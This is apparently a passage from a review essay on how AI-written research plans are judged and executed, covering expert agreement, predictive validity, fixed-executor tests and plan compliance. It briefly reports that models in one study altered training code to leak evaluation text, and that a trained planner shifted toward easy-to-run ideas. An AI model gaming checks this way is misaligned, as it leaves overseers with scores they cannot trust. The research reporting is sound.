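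The blinding only partly worked. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, and both AI reviewers correctly identified all 32 plans. Some of the human reviewers' guesses had little to do with the text. For example, one reviewer chose "AI" because they had "already selected two humans". Asking a model to score the plans before guessing their origin didn't remove its preference for AI plans.

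The near-tie in the human reviewers' scores also depends on who wrote the human plans. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but one thin plan, on gravitational waves, scored 2.4 and pulled down the human average. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it, but much of this correlation arises because they calculate the lead by subtracting the human plan's score. The scores suggest that in mid-2025, models could write a one-page plan about as good as one from a junior specialist who may not have tried very hard.

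Evidence from AI safety is similar but weaker. In a side experiment for *TASTE*, researchers chose model-written proposals over paraphrased human ones about half the time. They also agreed with each other only about half the time, so guessing might have produced the same result. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals, which people had picked from a batch of 40, in the fellowship's real selection round. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

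### Expert preference as ground truth

Experts often disagree when they judge research proposals. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), annotators choosing the better of two proposals reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who rated social science pitches in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) agreed barely more than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.049. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students compared model-written proposals with ones derived from human work and were unanimous on only 6.7% to 11.7% of pairs. They were unanimous on 26.7% to 31.7% when the rival proposals came from a simpler prompt, so the disagreement is partly due to how similar the proposals are.

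Experts may agree more often when asked narrower questions. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts agreed 80% of the time on which proposal would have more citation impact and 87% of the time on which was more original, but they had only 15 pairs in common.

Disagreement on this scale doesn't make expert votes useless. Suppose that one plan in each pair really is better, and that every expert picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

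*A* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If *A* is 53%, as it was before discussion in TASTE, *q* is about 62%. A single expert is unreliable at that level, but the majority of 15 such experts would be right about 83% of the time. Averages over many pairs are even more stable. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their ranking of writers with a random half of the researchers, the order hardly changed (average rank correlation 0.98).

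By the same reasoning, a judge model can match an expert's label more often than two experts agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs of research reports, and treats this as a practical upper limit for any model trained on those labels. But if *A* is 71.4%, *q* is about 83%, so a model that always picked the better report would match an expert's label about 83% of the time. The 77% on TASTE isn't an upper limit either.

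Both assumptions behind expert preference can fail. Experts' errors aren't independent if the experts all like the same superficial features. The researchers in Chen and colleagues' study chose the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons between systems with similar ratings, and correcting for length changed the ranking noticeably.

Sometimes neither plan is better for everyone. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. About a third arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know the earlier work. More time and clearer writing could resolve most of these. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In one case, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, the other thought it lacked novelty, and they agreed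 to disagree. When preferences differ for this reason, a majority vote shows which priority is more common among the people asked.

Expert preference is therefore a reasonable standard for comparing planners over hundreds of pairs, if the evaluator controls for length and style. It is a poor standard for deciding whether a model chose correctly between two plans of similar quality. A judging benchmark scores the model's choice on each pair, so it has this problem unless it filters out close pairs, as TASTE does.

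The largest identified cause of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. One researcher may be right on these questions, but more voting won't reveal which. Finding out requires running the experiment, as Si and colleagues did in 2025 when they carried out human and AI research ideas and compared the results.

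## Whether judgements of a plan predict its results

Rating a plan before the work starts is useful only if higher-rated plans tend to produce better results. This property is called predictive validity, and it is usually measured by the correlation *r* between the ratings and the later results.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, work out what a correlation is worth to a team that can try only one of many ideas. If ratings and results both follow a bell curve, then on average

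gain from the top-rated idea = *r* × gain from the best idea,

with both gains measured from the average idea. At *r* = 0.2 the team gets a fifth of the gain it could have had, and at *r* = 0.7 it gets most of it.

We can't measure the correlation between a plan's ratings and its results from the rubric scores and expert votes in the last three sections, because nobody carried out the plans that the models wrote. Measuring it requires carrying out plans that have already been rated, including the unpromising ones, which takes months of skilled work.

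### Forty-three ideas carried out

The most direct evidence builds on a 2024 study in which Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research proposals by people and by an AI agent. The proposals were all for new ways of prompting a language model and covered seven topics in natural language processing (NLP). As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the study had 49 human proposals, 49 AI proposals that the system selected automatically and 49 AI proposals that a person selected. The team rewrote them all in one style and hid their origin from the reviewers, who rated the AI proposals as more novel and about equally feasible. The comparison was uneven because each person contributed one idea, while the agent generated many and kept a few.

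In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of the proposals. The researchers completed 24 of the AI proposals and 19 of the human ones. The agent that wrote the AI proposals used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The proposals were fairly close to research plans, with a method, a list of experimental steps and a fallback if the first results were poor.

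Each executor named the topics they preferred and received a random proposal from those topics, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Random assignment kept the executors from choosing the ideas that looked best. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews on a form much like the one from 2024.

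Executors were not allowed to substantially change the proposed method. They could change the details of the experiments if they listed every change for the team to check. The human proposals needed 2.9 changes on average and the AI proposals 3.1, mostly to datasets, models, metrics and the wording of prompts. One proposal was so vague that the executor had to invent the method, and the team dropped that project.

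The most damaging changes affected six AI proposals that called for people to assess the model's outputs. The executors replaced them with automatic scoring to save time and money. For one of the six, about adapting answers to different cultures, a reviewer of the original proposal had praised its use of native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised their absence. To test whether such changes explained the results, Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six projects, and the AI proposals' overall score fell by 2.01 points instead of 1.98. Reviewers also found the human and AI projects about equally faithful to the original proposals (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10).

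So the executors' changes don't explain why the two groups fared differently, but they do limit what can be concluded about planning from the study. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another included a comparison method that needs access to a model's internal workings, which the project's models didn't allow. The executors fixed both planning mistakes before any reviewer saw the finished work, so the final scores apply to partly repaired plans. An executor who followed the instructions literally would probably have had worse results.

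### How the scores changed

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the human ideas lost 0.63. On effectiveness, the AI ideas lost 1.88 points and the human ideas 0.05. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures.

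Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more effective than the human ideas before execution (6.00 versus 4.83) but less effective afterwards (4.13 versus 4.78). The later difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant when each review counts as a separate observation, but the first analysis is better because four reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas. The study gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse.

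The agent's selection process may be part of the reason. If a system generates many proposals and keeps the most appealing, some of those it keeps will look better than they are. A person who submits a single idea hasn't filtered it this way. Si and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would apply to any planner that writes many plans and keeps the one a judge model likes best.

Reviewers could overrate AI plans as a group and still rank them correctly against each other, for example if they added two points to every AI plan. The correlations between scores before and after execution measure how well reviewers ranked ideas within each group, and they are low. For the overall score, *r* was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.02 and 0.17 respectively. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards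 (*r* = −0.32).

These numbers are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.54. Noisy ratings also pull a correlation towards zero:

measured *r* = true *r* × √(reliability before × reliability after)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between ideas rather than from which reviewers rated them. If reliability were 0.5 both before and after execution, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. The study rules out the possibility that the ratings predict results well, but it doesn't show whether they are useless or modestly useful.

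Two other weaknesses are probably less serious. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons, according to Si and colleagues. The people assigned AI ideas also spent less time on them (94 hours, compared with 113 for human ideas), but these people were slightly more familiar with their topics.

The AI scores are dated, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model and newer models may write proposals that hold up better when executed. The low correlations for the human ideas don't depend on that model. They reflect how well experienced researchers can judge a proposal before it is executed, which is less likely to have changed.

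### Why reviewers rate finished work differently

Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said their verdict would be favourable only if the experiments succeeded. After execution, almost all reviewers discussed how well the method had performed.

The effectiveness scale also changed meaning. Reviewers first rated how effective a method was likely to be and later how it had compared with existing methods. On the later scale, 3 means the method roughly matched the alternatives, 5 means mixed results and 6 means noticeable improvements on some tests. The human ideas' average of 4.78 is therefore close to the score for mixed results.

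Reviewers also noticed flaws in the finished projects that they had missed in the proposals. They complained of missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable metrics, high computing costs and a lack of analysis. They could not have known from a proposal whether an untried prompt would work, but some of these flaws were already visible. For example, a reviewer can see without results that a plan compares its method only with the weakest alternatives. Review scores might therefore predict results better if reviewers were asked directly about such comparisons instead of how exciting the idea is.

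Rewriting a proposal can make it more attractive even when nobody has learned anything new. For each of 26 ideas, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) paired the version that the authors had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge reading only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting the judge search the literature didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have worked better, so these preferences weren't necessarily mistakes, but the judge had no results to support them.

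### Novelty and effectiveness in MLRC-Bench

In MLRC-Bench, a 2025 benchmark built from seven machine learning research competitions, agents propose a method and implement it in a supplied codebase. A hidden test measures how much the method improves on a baseline, compared with a human solution. Zhang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.06 between ratings of the methods' novelty and their performance on this test.

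This is close to no relation, so a team that wanted to win the competition would gain almost nothing by choosing the method that raters found most innovative. The raters may still have judged novelty correctly, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, effectiveness isn't a measure of novelty. A completely new method can lose to one that is twenty years old. Checking the novelty ratings would require comparing the methods thoroughly with earlier work.

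The result also depends on how well the agents implemented their methods. A novel method usually has less existing code to copy, so an agent may be more likely to make mistakes implementing it. If novel methods were better on average but harder to implement, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Raters might do better if they had to predict the result itself. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked models and experts to read descriptions of two ideas and say which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. (Si worked on both studies.) The ideas might be two ways of jailbreaking a model, for example, and the right answer would be the one that succeeded on more of the benchmarks.

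Both ideas in a pair come from the same conference paper, because results from different papers may differ for unrelated reasons, such as the amount of tuning. The team dropped ties and pairs tested on fewer than three benchmarks, and removed results from the descriptions of the ideas. It used 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair contained at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

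Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of the older pairs and added a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. This system chose correctly for 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 chose correctly for about half.

Wen and colleagues call the untrained models no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this doubtful. They gave each model every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random both times would score 25%. A score of 52% could come from a model that guesses at random the first time and then repeats its choice, or from one that is consistent on 70% of pairs and right on about 74% of those.

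For a human comparison, the team had five researchers judge each of 45 NLP pairs, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The researchers answered each pair only once, so the order rule penalised the system but not them. Even so, 45 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. If the two results came from independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The researchers' result matches the low correlations among the executed ideas, although nine minutes is not much time to compare two research methods.

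The new method in a paper usually beats the older ones, and a model trained on published papers may have learned which methods tend to get published. It could then score well by guessing which idea the paper proposed. Wen and colleagues checked for a preference for newer ideas and found that accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested 289 possible shortcuts suggested by a model. For 34 of them, the system's accuracy dropped below 62% on pairs where the shortcut would give the wrong answer. For example, the system had some tendency to prefer ideas tailored to a specific task.

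The hardest test used 33 unpublished results from the projects that Si and colleagues had commissioned. The system had to predict whether each new idea had beaten its baseline, and it was right for 21 of them (63.6%). With only 33 predictions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the ideas beat their baselines. If 20 had failed to, always predicting failure would have been right 20 times, one fewer than the system.

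Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) partly confirmed the main result in a May follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, using the same order rule. They also tested their models on the pairs from the 2025 study.

| Correct choices (%) | 2025 test pairs | 45 pairs given to experts | 2026 NLP pairs | 2026 pairs from other fields |
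|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | | 48.9 | | |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 51.4 | | | |
| Wen and colleagues' system | 77.0 | 64.4 | | |
| GPT-5, not fine-tuned | | | 61.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 63.4 | | 77.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 67.5 | | 71.4 | 49.1 |

Training on past outcomes clearly helps, even in a small model and on pairs that another team collected. But outside NLP, where random guessing would score about 25%, no model reached 50%. The leaderboard pairs also compare results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues had avoided, so a newer entry may win because it used a stronger base model. Most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the largest gaps.

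Models could also predict well without giving good reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations of past outcomes, so that it explained each choice before making it, its accuracy was only 48%. The version of Qwen3-8B that did best on the 2025 pairs sometimes justified a choice on the grounds that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. Such a model could help a team decide what to run first, but not how to improve the plan.

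### Predicting how much a change will help

Three studies from October 2026 test current models on a narrower prediction task. The model receives a working system and a proposed change, and must predict the resulting score.

Bansal and colleagues tested how well five models could predict the effect on the score of 269 changes to solutions for eight Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an *R*² of 0.49 (*r* = 0.7), and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an *R*² of 0.13. Every model underestimated large effects. When an idea raised the score by two standard deviations, even Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2.

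An *r* of 0.7 is far above anything in the study by Si and colleagues, but the tasks differ in ways that favour the models. To get a wide spread of results, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to be designed to make the score worse. Many of these changes had the opposite effect, but the mix is still easier to sort than proposals that were all meant to succeed. The predictors also saw the code for each change, which a judge of plans would not have, and the three strongest did worse without it.

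Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether records of earlier experiments help a model predict experimental results. Their experiments covered pretraining, later training and faster inference, and used over 171,000 GPU-hours in total. When Claude Opus 5 had no records, its predicted gains had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains across five settings. Given the results of earlier experiments in the same setting, its average rose to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped, but less.

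Experience increased the correlation much more than extra reasoning did. On one small language model, raising Opus 5 from low to maximum reasoning effort increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while keeping the effort low and adding the records increased it to 0.89. If this holds for research plans, the same planner should make better judgements in the middle of a project than at the beginning, and a test that collects a plan before any results exist will not measure that improvement.

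The third study is part of *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark in which one agent designs experiments and another runs them. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. To estimate how much prediction error was unavoidable, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine more times each with different random seeds. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the last score and the unavoidable error. Progress has been gradual, and on the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around 2030.

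Together these studies make it likely that research results are at least partly predictable. A current model can usefully rank small, well-described changes to a system it can inspect, especially when it knows what others have already tried. The evidence is much weaker for new methods described in two pages, which are closer to what a judge of research plans receives. The 2026 studies also measured predictions of a number, while most of the ratings in the study by Si and colleagues covered novelty, excitement and overall quality. A reviewer who rates a proposal as exciting isn't necessarily predicting that it will work.

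### Sound plans with negative results

All of these studies count a plan as better if its method performed better. But a good plan can lead to the correct conclusion that the idea doesn't work.

In the project on mislabelled customer messages, suppose that filtering out the messages with the largest early errors helps no more than removing messages at random. This result would get about a 3 on the effectiveness scale that Si and colleagues used. The plan would still be good, because the comparison with random removal gives the company a clear answer and lets it stop spending money on the filter. A worse plan might have compared the filter only with a badly tuned classifier. The filter would then have seemed to help, and the project would have scored higher for effectiveness.

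Si and colleagues' reviewers scored soundness, including whether the experiments were well designed to test the idea, separately from effectiveness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.44, so reviewers distinguished them to some extent. The AI projects scored lower on soundness as well (4.73 against 5.38, averaged over all the reviews), so negative results are unlikely to be the only reason for their low overall scores. Nobody rated soundness before execution, though, so the study has no correlation between ratings before and after execution for the measure that comes closest to the quality of a plan.

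Rewarding success also encourages planners to choose safe experiments. If a team thinks an experiment has a probability *p* of succeeding, the information it expects from finding out, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

An experiment with an even chance of success yields one bit of information on average, while one that is 95% certain to succeed yields 0.29. A planner rewarded for success would pick the second, although the team would learn less than a third as much from it. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that a researcher who can already predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment and can use the computing budget for a less certain one. The result also has to affect what the team does next, since even a coin toss has an uncertain result.

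An evaluator could reduce the problem by hiding the results of the finished experiments and asking reviewers whether the experiments could have answered the research question, whatever the answer was. The evaluator could then compare those judgements with ratings of the original plan to test whether people or models can recognise a sound plan in advance. The evaluator would measure separately how often the proposed methods succeeded.

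## Running plans from different planners through one executor

Recruiting dozens of researchers to spend three months carrying out plans is too expensive to repeat for every new model. An AI agent can do the work far more cheaply. An evaluator can also give every plan to the same agent, whereas people differ in skill and rarely have time for more than one project.

In a fixed-executor test, several planners write plans for the same research goals. One executor then carries out every plan with the same tools, starting code and computing budget, and the results are scored the same way, so only the plans differ. Because the test needs no reference plan, an unusual plan earns full credit if it works.

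### Why one executor may not settle a ranking

The score of a run is the sum of five parts:

score = overall average + planner effect + executor effect + interaction + noise

The planner effect is how far a planner's average score across all executors is above or below the overall average. The executor effect is the same difference for an executor's average score across all planners. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular planner and executor score together than those two effects predict. The noise is random variation, including which plan the planner happened to write.

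Suppose planner A writes brief plans that leave the details to the executor, while planner B spells out every comparison and setting. A strong executor and a weak one each carry out plans from both planners.

| | Strong executor | Weak executor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Planner B | 58 | 40 | 49 |

Planner A leads planner B by 2 points with the strong executor but trails by 20 with the weak one, so B leads by 9 on average across the two. The strong executor can work out what A's plans leave out, but the weak one needs the detail in B's plans.

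The overall average is 44.5, and the planner effects are −4.5 for A and +4.5 for B. With the strong executor, the interaction adds 5.5 points to A's score and subtracts 5.5 from B's. A's 2-point lead with that executor is the sum of −9 from the planner effects and +11 from the interaction. An evaluator who uses only the strong executor can't separate these parts. More runs would reduce the noise but not change the interaction, so testing with one fixed executor may not show which planner is better.

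A crossed design runs every planner's plans through every executor, several times each so that the evaluator can tell an interaction between planner and executor from noise. A planner's average score across executors still depends on which executors the evaluator chose. In the example, a company that sends a share *w* of its projects to the strong executor gets better results from A only if 2*w* > 20(1 − *w*), which requires *w* to be above about 91%.

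Small leads also take more runs to confirm. If scores for the same pair have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of *n* runs each has a standard error of 10√(2/*n*). A's 2-point lead would need 200 runs per planner to reach twice its standard error, while B's 20-point lead would need two.

### Ideas from several models, coded by GPT-5

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an automatic executor that can run hundreds of machine learning ideas in parallel. Its implementer gives a language model the idea and the starting code, and the model writes ten candidate sets of edits. If a set doesn't fit the existing code, the model gets the error log and can revise its edits up to twice. The implementer keeps the first set that fits. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the experiment and uploads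 the results. If the program crashes, the worker stops and the idea gets no score. These steps check that the edits fit and the program runs, but not that the code correctly implements the idea.

The ideas address two problems. The first is to improve nanoGPT, a small codebase for training language models from scratch. The executor trains a 124-million-parameter model for 25 minutes, and the score is the model's loss on unseen text. The starting code reaches 3.255, and lower is better. The second is to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method used here to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at mathematics. The training time is again fixed, and the score is the model's highest accuracy on a validation set during training. The starting code reaches 48.0%.

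Early in the project, models repeatedly changed the nanoGPT code so that it leaked the text the trained model was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then froze the evaluation settings and had the trained model predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in the final test.

In one comparison, Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas and wrote the code for them, a set-up called self-execution. In the other, GPT-5 wrote the code for every model's ideas, so the executor was fixed.

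| Planner | Executor | Problem | Ideas completed (%) | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Itself | GRPO | 84 | 60.4% accuracy |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GRPO | 42 | |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Itself | nanoGPT | 90 | |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | nanoGPT | 78 | |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Itself | nanoGPT | Over 90 | 3.237 loss |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 | GRPO | | 50.2% accuracy |
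| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 | nanoGPT | | 3.238 loss |

On GRPO, switching the executor to GPT-5 halved the number of Sonnet's ideas that produced a result, from 42 to 21 out of 50. The difference on nanoGPT, 45 against 39, is small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator couldn't judge the quality of an idea that produced no result, so more than half of Sonnet's GRPO ideas would go unjudged with GPT-5 as the executor.

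The drop on GRPO has two possible explanations. GPT-5 may have been the weaker coder in this system, and it did complete fewer of its own ideas than either Claude model. Or Sonnet may have been especially good at coding its own ideas. Si and colleagues ran three of the four combinations needed to tell these explanations apart, but didn't have Sonnet code GPT-5's ideas.

The planners' best results are hard to compare. Opus and Qwen3-235B reached almost the same loss on nanoGPT, but Opus coded its own ideas and GPT-5 coded Qwen's, so the near-tie doesn't show that they plan equally well. The best result from 50 ideas also depends on how many of them run. If each completed idea has a 5% chance of beating some high score, the chance that at least one beats it is 88% with 42 completed ideas and 66% with 21, even though the planner and the ideas are the same.

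### Planners that propose what the executor can build

Si and colleagues found that the code mostly failed when an idea needed complicated changes or software that the system didn't support. These failures bias the comparison against planners that propose ambitious changes. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a thesis that includes the same experiment, Yang (2026) describes the failed runs as noise in the scores, which would be right if they were spread randomly over ideas.

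One failed idea, from Opus, was to blend information from the previous two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. Si and colleagues point out that this closely resembles a recently published technique, the "canon layer". Another failed idea combined skip connections, which pass information around some of a model's layers, with learned weights. A version of it appears in the best nanoGPT recipe that the project found, so the idea had some promise.

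The bias becomes obvious when a planner can learn from it. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to propose ideas. The reward was each idea's result, or zero if the idea failed to run. On the GRPO task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. The whole rise could have come from more ideas running to completion. If completed ideas had averaged 45% accuracy throughout, a rise in the completion rate from 56% to 76% would have been enough.

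On nanoGPT, the trained planner proposed one of two simple changes in 119 of 128 ideas, up from 51 before training: replacing one type of normalisation layer with another, or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. Both are easy to code. An evaluator who ranks planners by their average score through a fixed executor, counting failures as zero, also gives planners an incentive to propose ideas that are easy to code. Reporting the completion rate separately from the average score of completed ideas would at least make this incentive visible.

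Si and colleagues also ran a longer search, in which each model saw the results of earlier ideas before proposing more. Within ten rounds, Sonnet raised accuracy on GRPO to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. Opus cut the time to reach a target loss on nanoGPT from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record stood at about 2.1 minutes in December 2025. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas in this search, so these results measure planning and coding together.

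One idea from the search shows how poorly such a score measures the quality of a plan. Sonnet proposed giving the mathematics model a "working memory" of formulas from earlier problems, and the run reached 58.0%, ten points above the starting code. But the proposal also switched to a simpler training objective and a higher learning rate, a change that Sonnet had already found to work well. Tuning settings like these, with no new algorithm, had reached 69.4%. Only a run with the new settings and no memory would show whether the memory helped, hurt or had no effect.

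A good research plan would include a control run, but the executor gives each idea only one training run and one score, so a plan gains nothing by including a control or repeating an experiment. In this respect, the test compares research ideas that come with coding instructions, rather than full research plans.

### Plans from four kinds of training

Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Liberates*, ran something closer to full research plans through one executor to find out what kind of example best teaches a model to plan. A large Qwen model wrote two sets of examples from the works that published papers cite. For the "hindsight" set, it also had a summary of the published paper and reconstructed a path from the cited works to that paper. For the "foresight" set, it had only the cited works and proposed a new direction. The team trained one model on hindsight examples, another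 on foresight examples and a third on both, and compared them with an untrained copy.

All four models then wrote plans from the same cited works, without access to the papers that cite them. The coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex received each plan along with the cited works and had to produce a working code repository and a short paper. A judge model from a different family rated the results for executability, scientific grounding and usefulness. The agent also did the task with no plan, and with a human-written general planning prompt.

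Plans from all three trained models led to higher ratings than either of these baselines on all three criteria, and the hindsight model's plans led to the highest ratings. Giving the agent a plan therefore seems to have helped, even though the agent could have made its own from the same reading.

The ranking of the four planners is much less certain, because the ratings are averages over only five sets of cited works. If the planners were equally good and scores on the three criteria tended to rise and fall together, each planner would come first on all three nearly a quarter of the time. Mooney and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only a small sample of computer science tasks. The judge also rated a repository and a paper rather than measuring whether the proposed method beat a baseline.

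Length is another possible explanation. The hindsight examples averaged 2,918 tokens and the foresight examples 2,031, so the hindsight model probably learned to write longer plans. In one pair compared by Mooney and colleagues, the hindsight plan specifies the dataset, size limits and architecture early, while the foresight plan opens with a broad hypothesis. The hindsight plan may be easier for a coding agent to turn into a repository even if the research behind it is no better. Limiting all four planners to the same length and headings would test this.

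### Every planner with every executor

In the clearest crossed design, agents do tasks on websites, such as finding and buying a product, rather than research. For *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) chose 158 tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without an explicit plan. GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each served as planner and as executor, in all nine combinations. The planner wrote one plan at the start from the goal and a screenshot, and the executor had up to 30 actions to carry it out. Each pair tried every task five times.

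The next table gives the share of tasks that each pair solved at least once, when the plans were ordinary lists of steps.

| | GPT executor (%) | Qwen executor (%) | Gemini executor (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT planner | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen planner | 5.4 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Gemini planner | 7.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Average | 5.8 | 3.6 | 8.4 | |

The planners' ranking with the GPT executor is the reverse of their ranking with the Gemini executor. An evaluator who saw only the first column would pick Gemini as the best planner, while one who saw only the last would pick GPT. The choice of executor also affected scores more than the choice of planner, with averages differing by up to 4.8 points between executors and up to 1.7 between planners.

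The GPT executor solved 11 tasks with Gemini's plans and 8 with GPT's, though, and with so few tasks a gap of three could easily be luck. The gap with the Gemini executor is larger, at 17 tasks against 9, but still not conclusive. The study gives a realistic example of the problem in the invented table, but it doesn't prove that these particular models interact in this way.

The format of the plans also mattered, and its effect depended on the executor. Averaged over the three planners, changing from a list of steps to a checklist of requirements raised the share of tasks solved by the Qwen executor from 3.6% to 6.1% and lowered the GPT executor's share from 5.8% to 3.9%. Using one format to be fair to all the planners may therefore still favour some executors. The percentages themselves don't transfer to research, because the models are from 2024 and 2025 and navigating a website needs none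 of the controls and measurements that a research plan does.

### When the executor departs from the plan

A fixed-executor test compares plans only to the extent that the executor follows them (*plan compliance*). An executor may repair a bad plan, as people did in the 2025 study when a proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. It may also carry out a good one badly, or ignore the plan and do what it would have done anyway.

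Ignoring the plan makes planners look more alike. Suppose the executor follows any plan with probability *c*, and otherwise falls back on its own approach, which scores the same whoever wrote the plan. Then

observed difference = *c* × true difference.

If *c* is 0.3, a true difference of 20 points appears as 6 points, and detecting it takes about eleven times as many runs. The executor's repairs also narrow differences, because they help bad plans more than good ones. Coding errors can raise or lower a planner's rank, depending on whether its plans are easier or harder to code than the others'.

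A plan can get a respectable score even when its implementation is wrong. In one GRPO idea documented by Si and colleagues, Sonnet proposed training the model on equivalent versions of each problem, with different variable names and wording. Sonnet's code renames a variable by replacing the letter everywhere in the text, so changing *n* to *m* also turns "number" into "mumber". It also leaves the answer unchanged, even if the answer contains the renamed variable. The run still finished with an accuracy of 56.2%, well above that of the starting code, and would appear in a results table as a successful test of the idea.

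Liu, Dehghan and colleagues studied compliance directly in software repair. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, edit the code, and validate the fix. Their compliance score combines three fractions, each between 0 and 1:

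compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the share of planned phases that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work the plan doesn't mention. A run that finds the code, edits it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, which gives a compliance of 0.63. That may seem fairly high for an agent that never tested anything, so the three fractions are more informative than the total.

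The four models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases but often left some out or did them in the wrong order. Devstral-small followed the planned phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-R1 complied least, so an evaluator who used it as the fixed executor would learn less about the plans than one who used Devstral-small.

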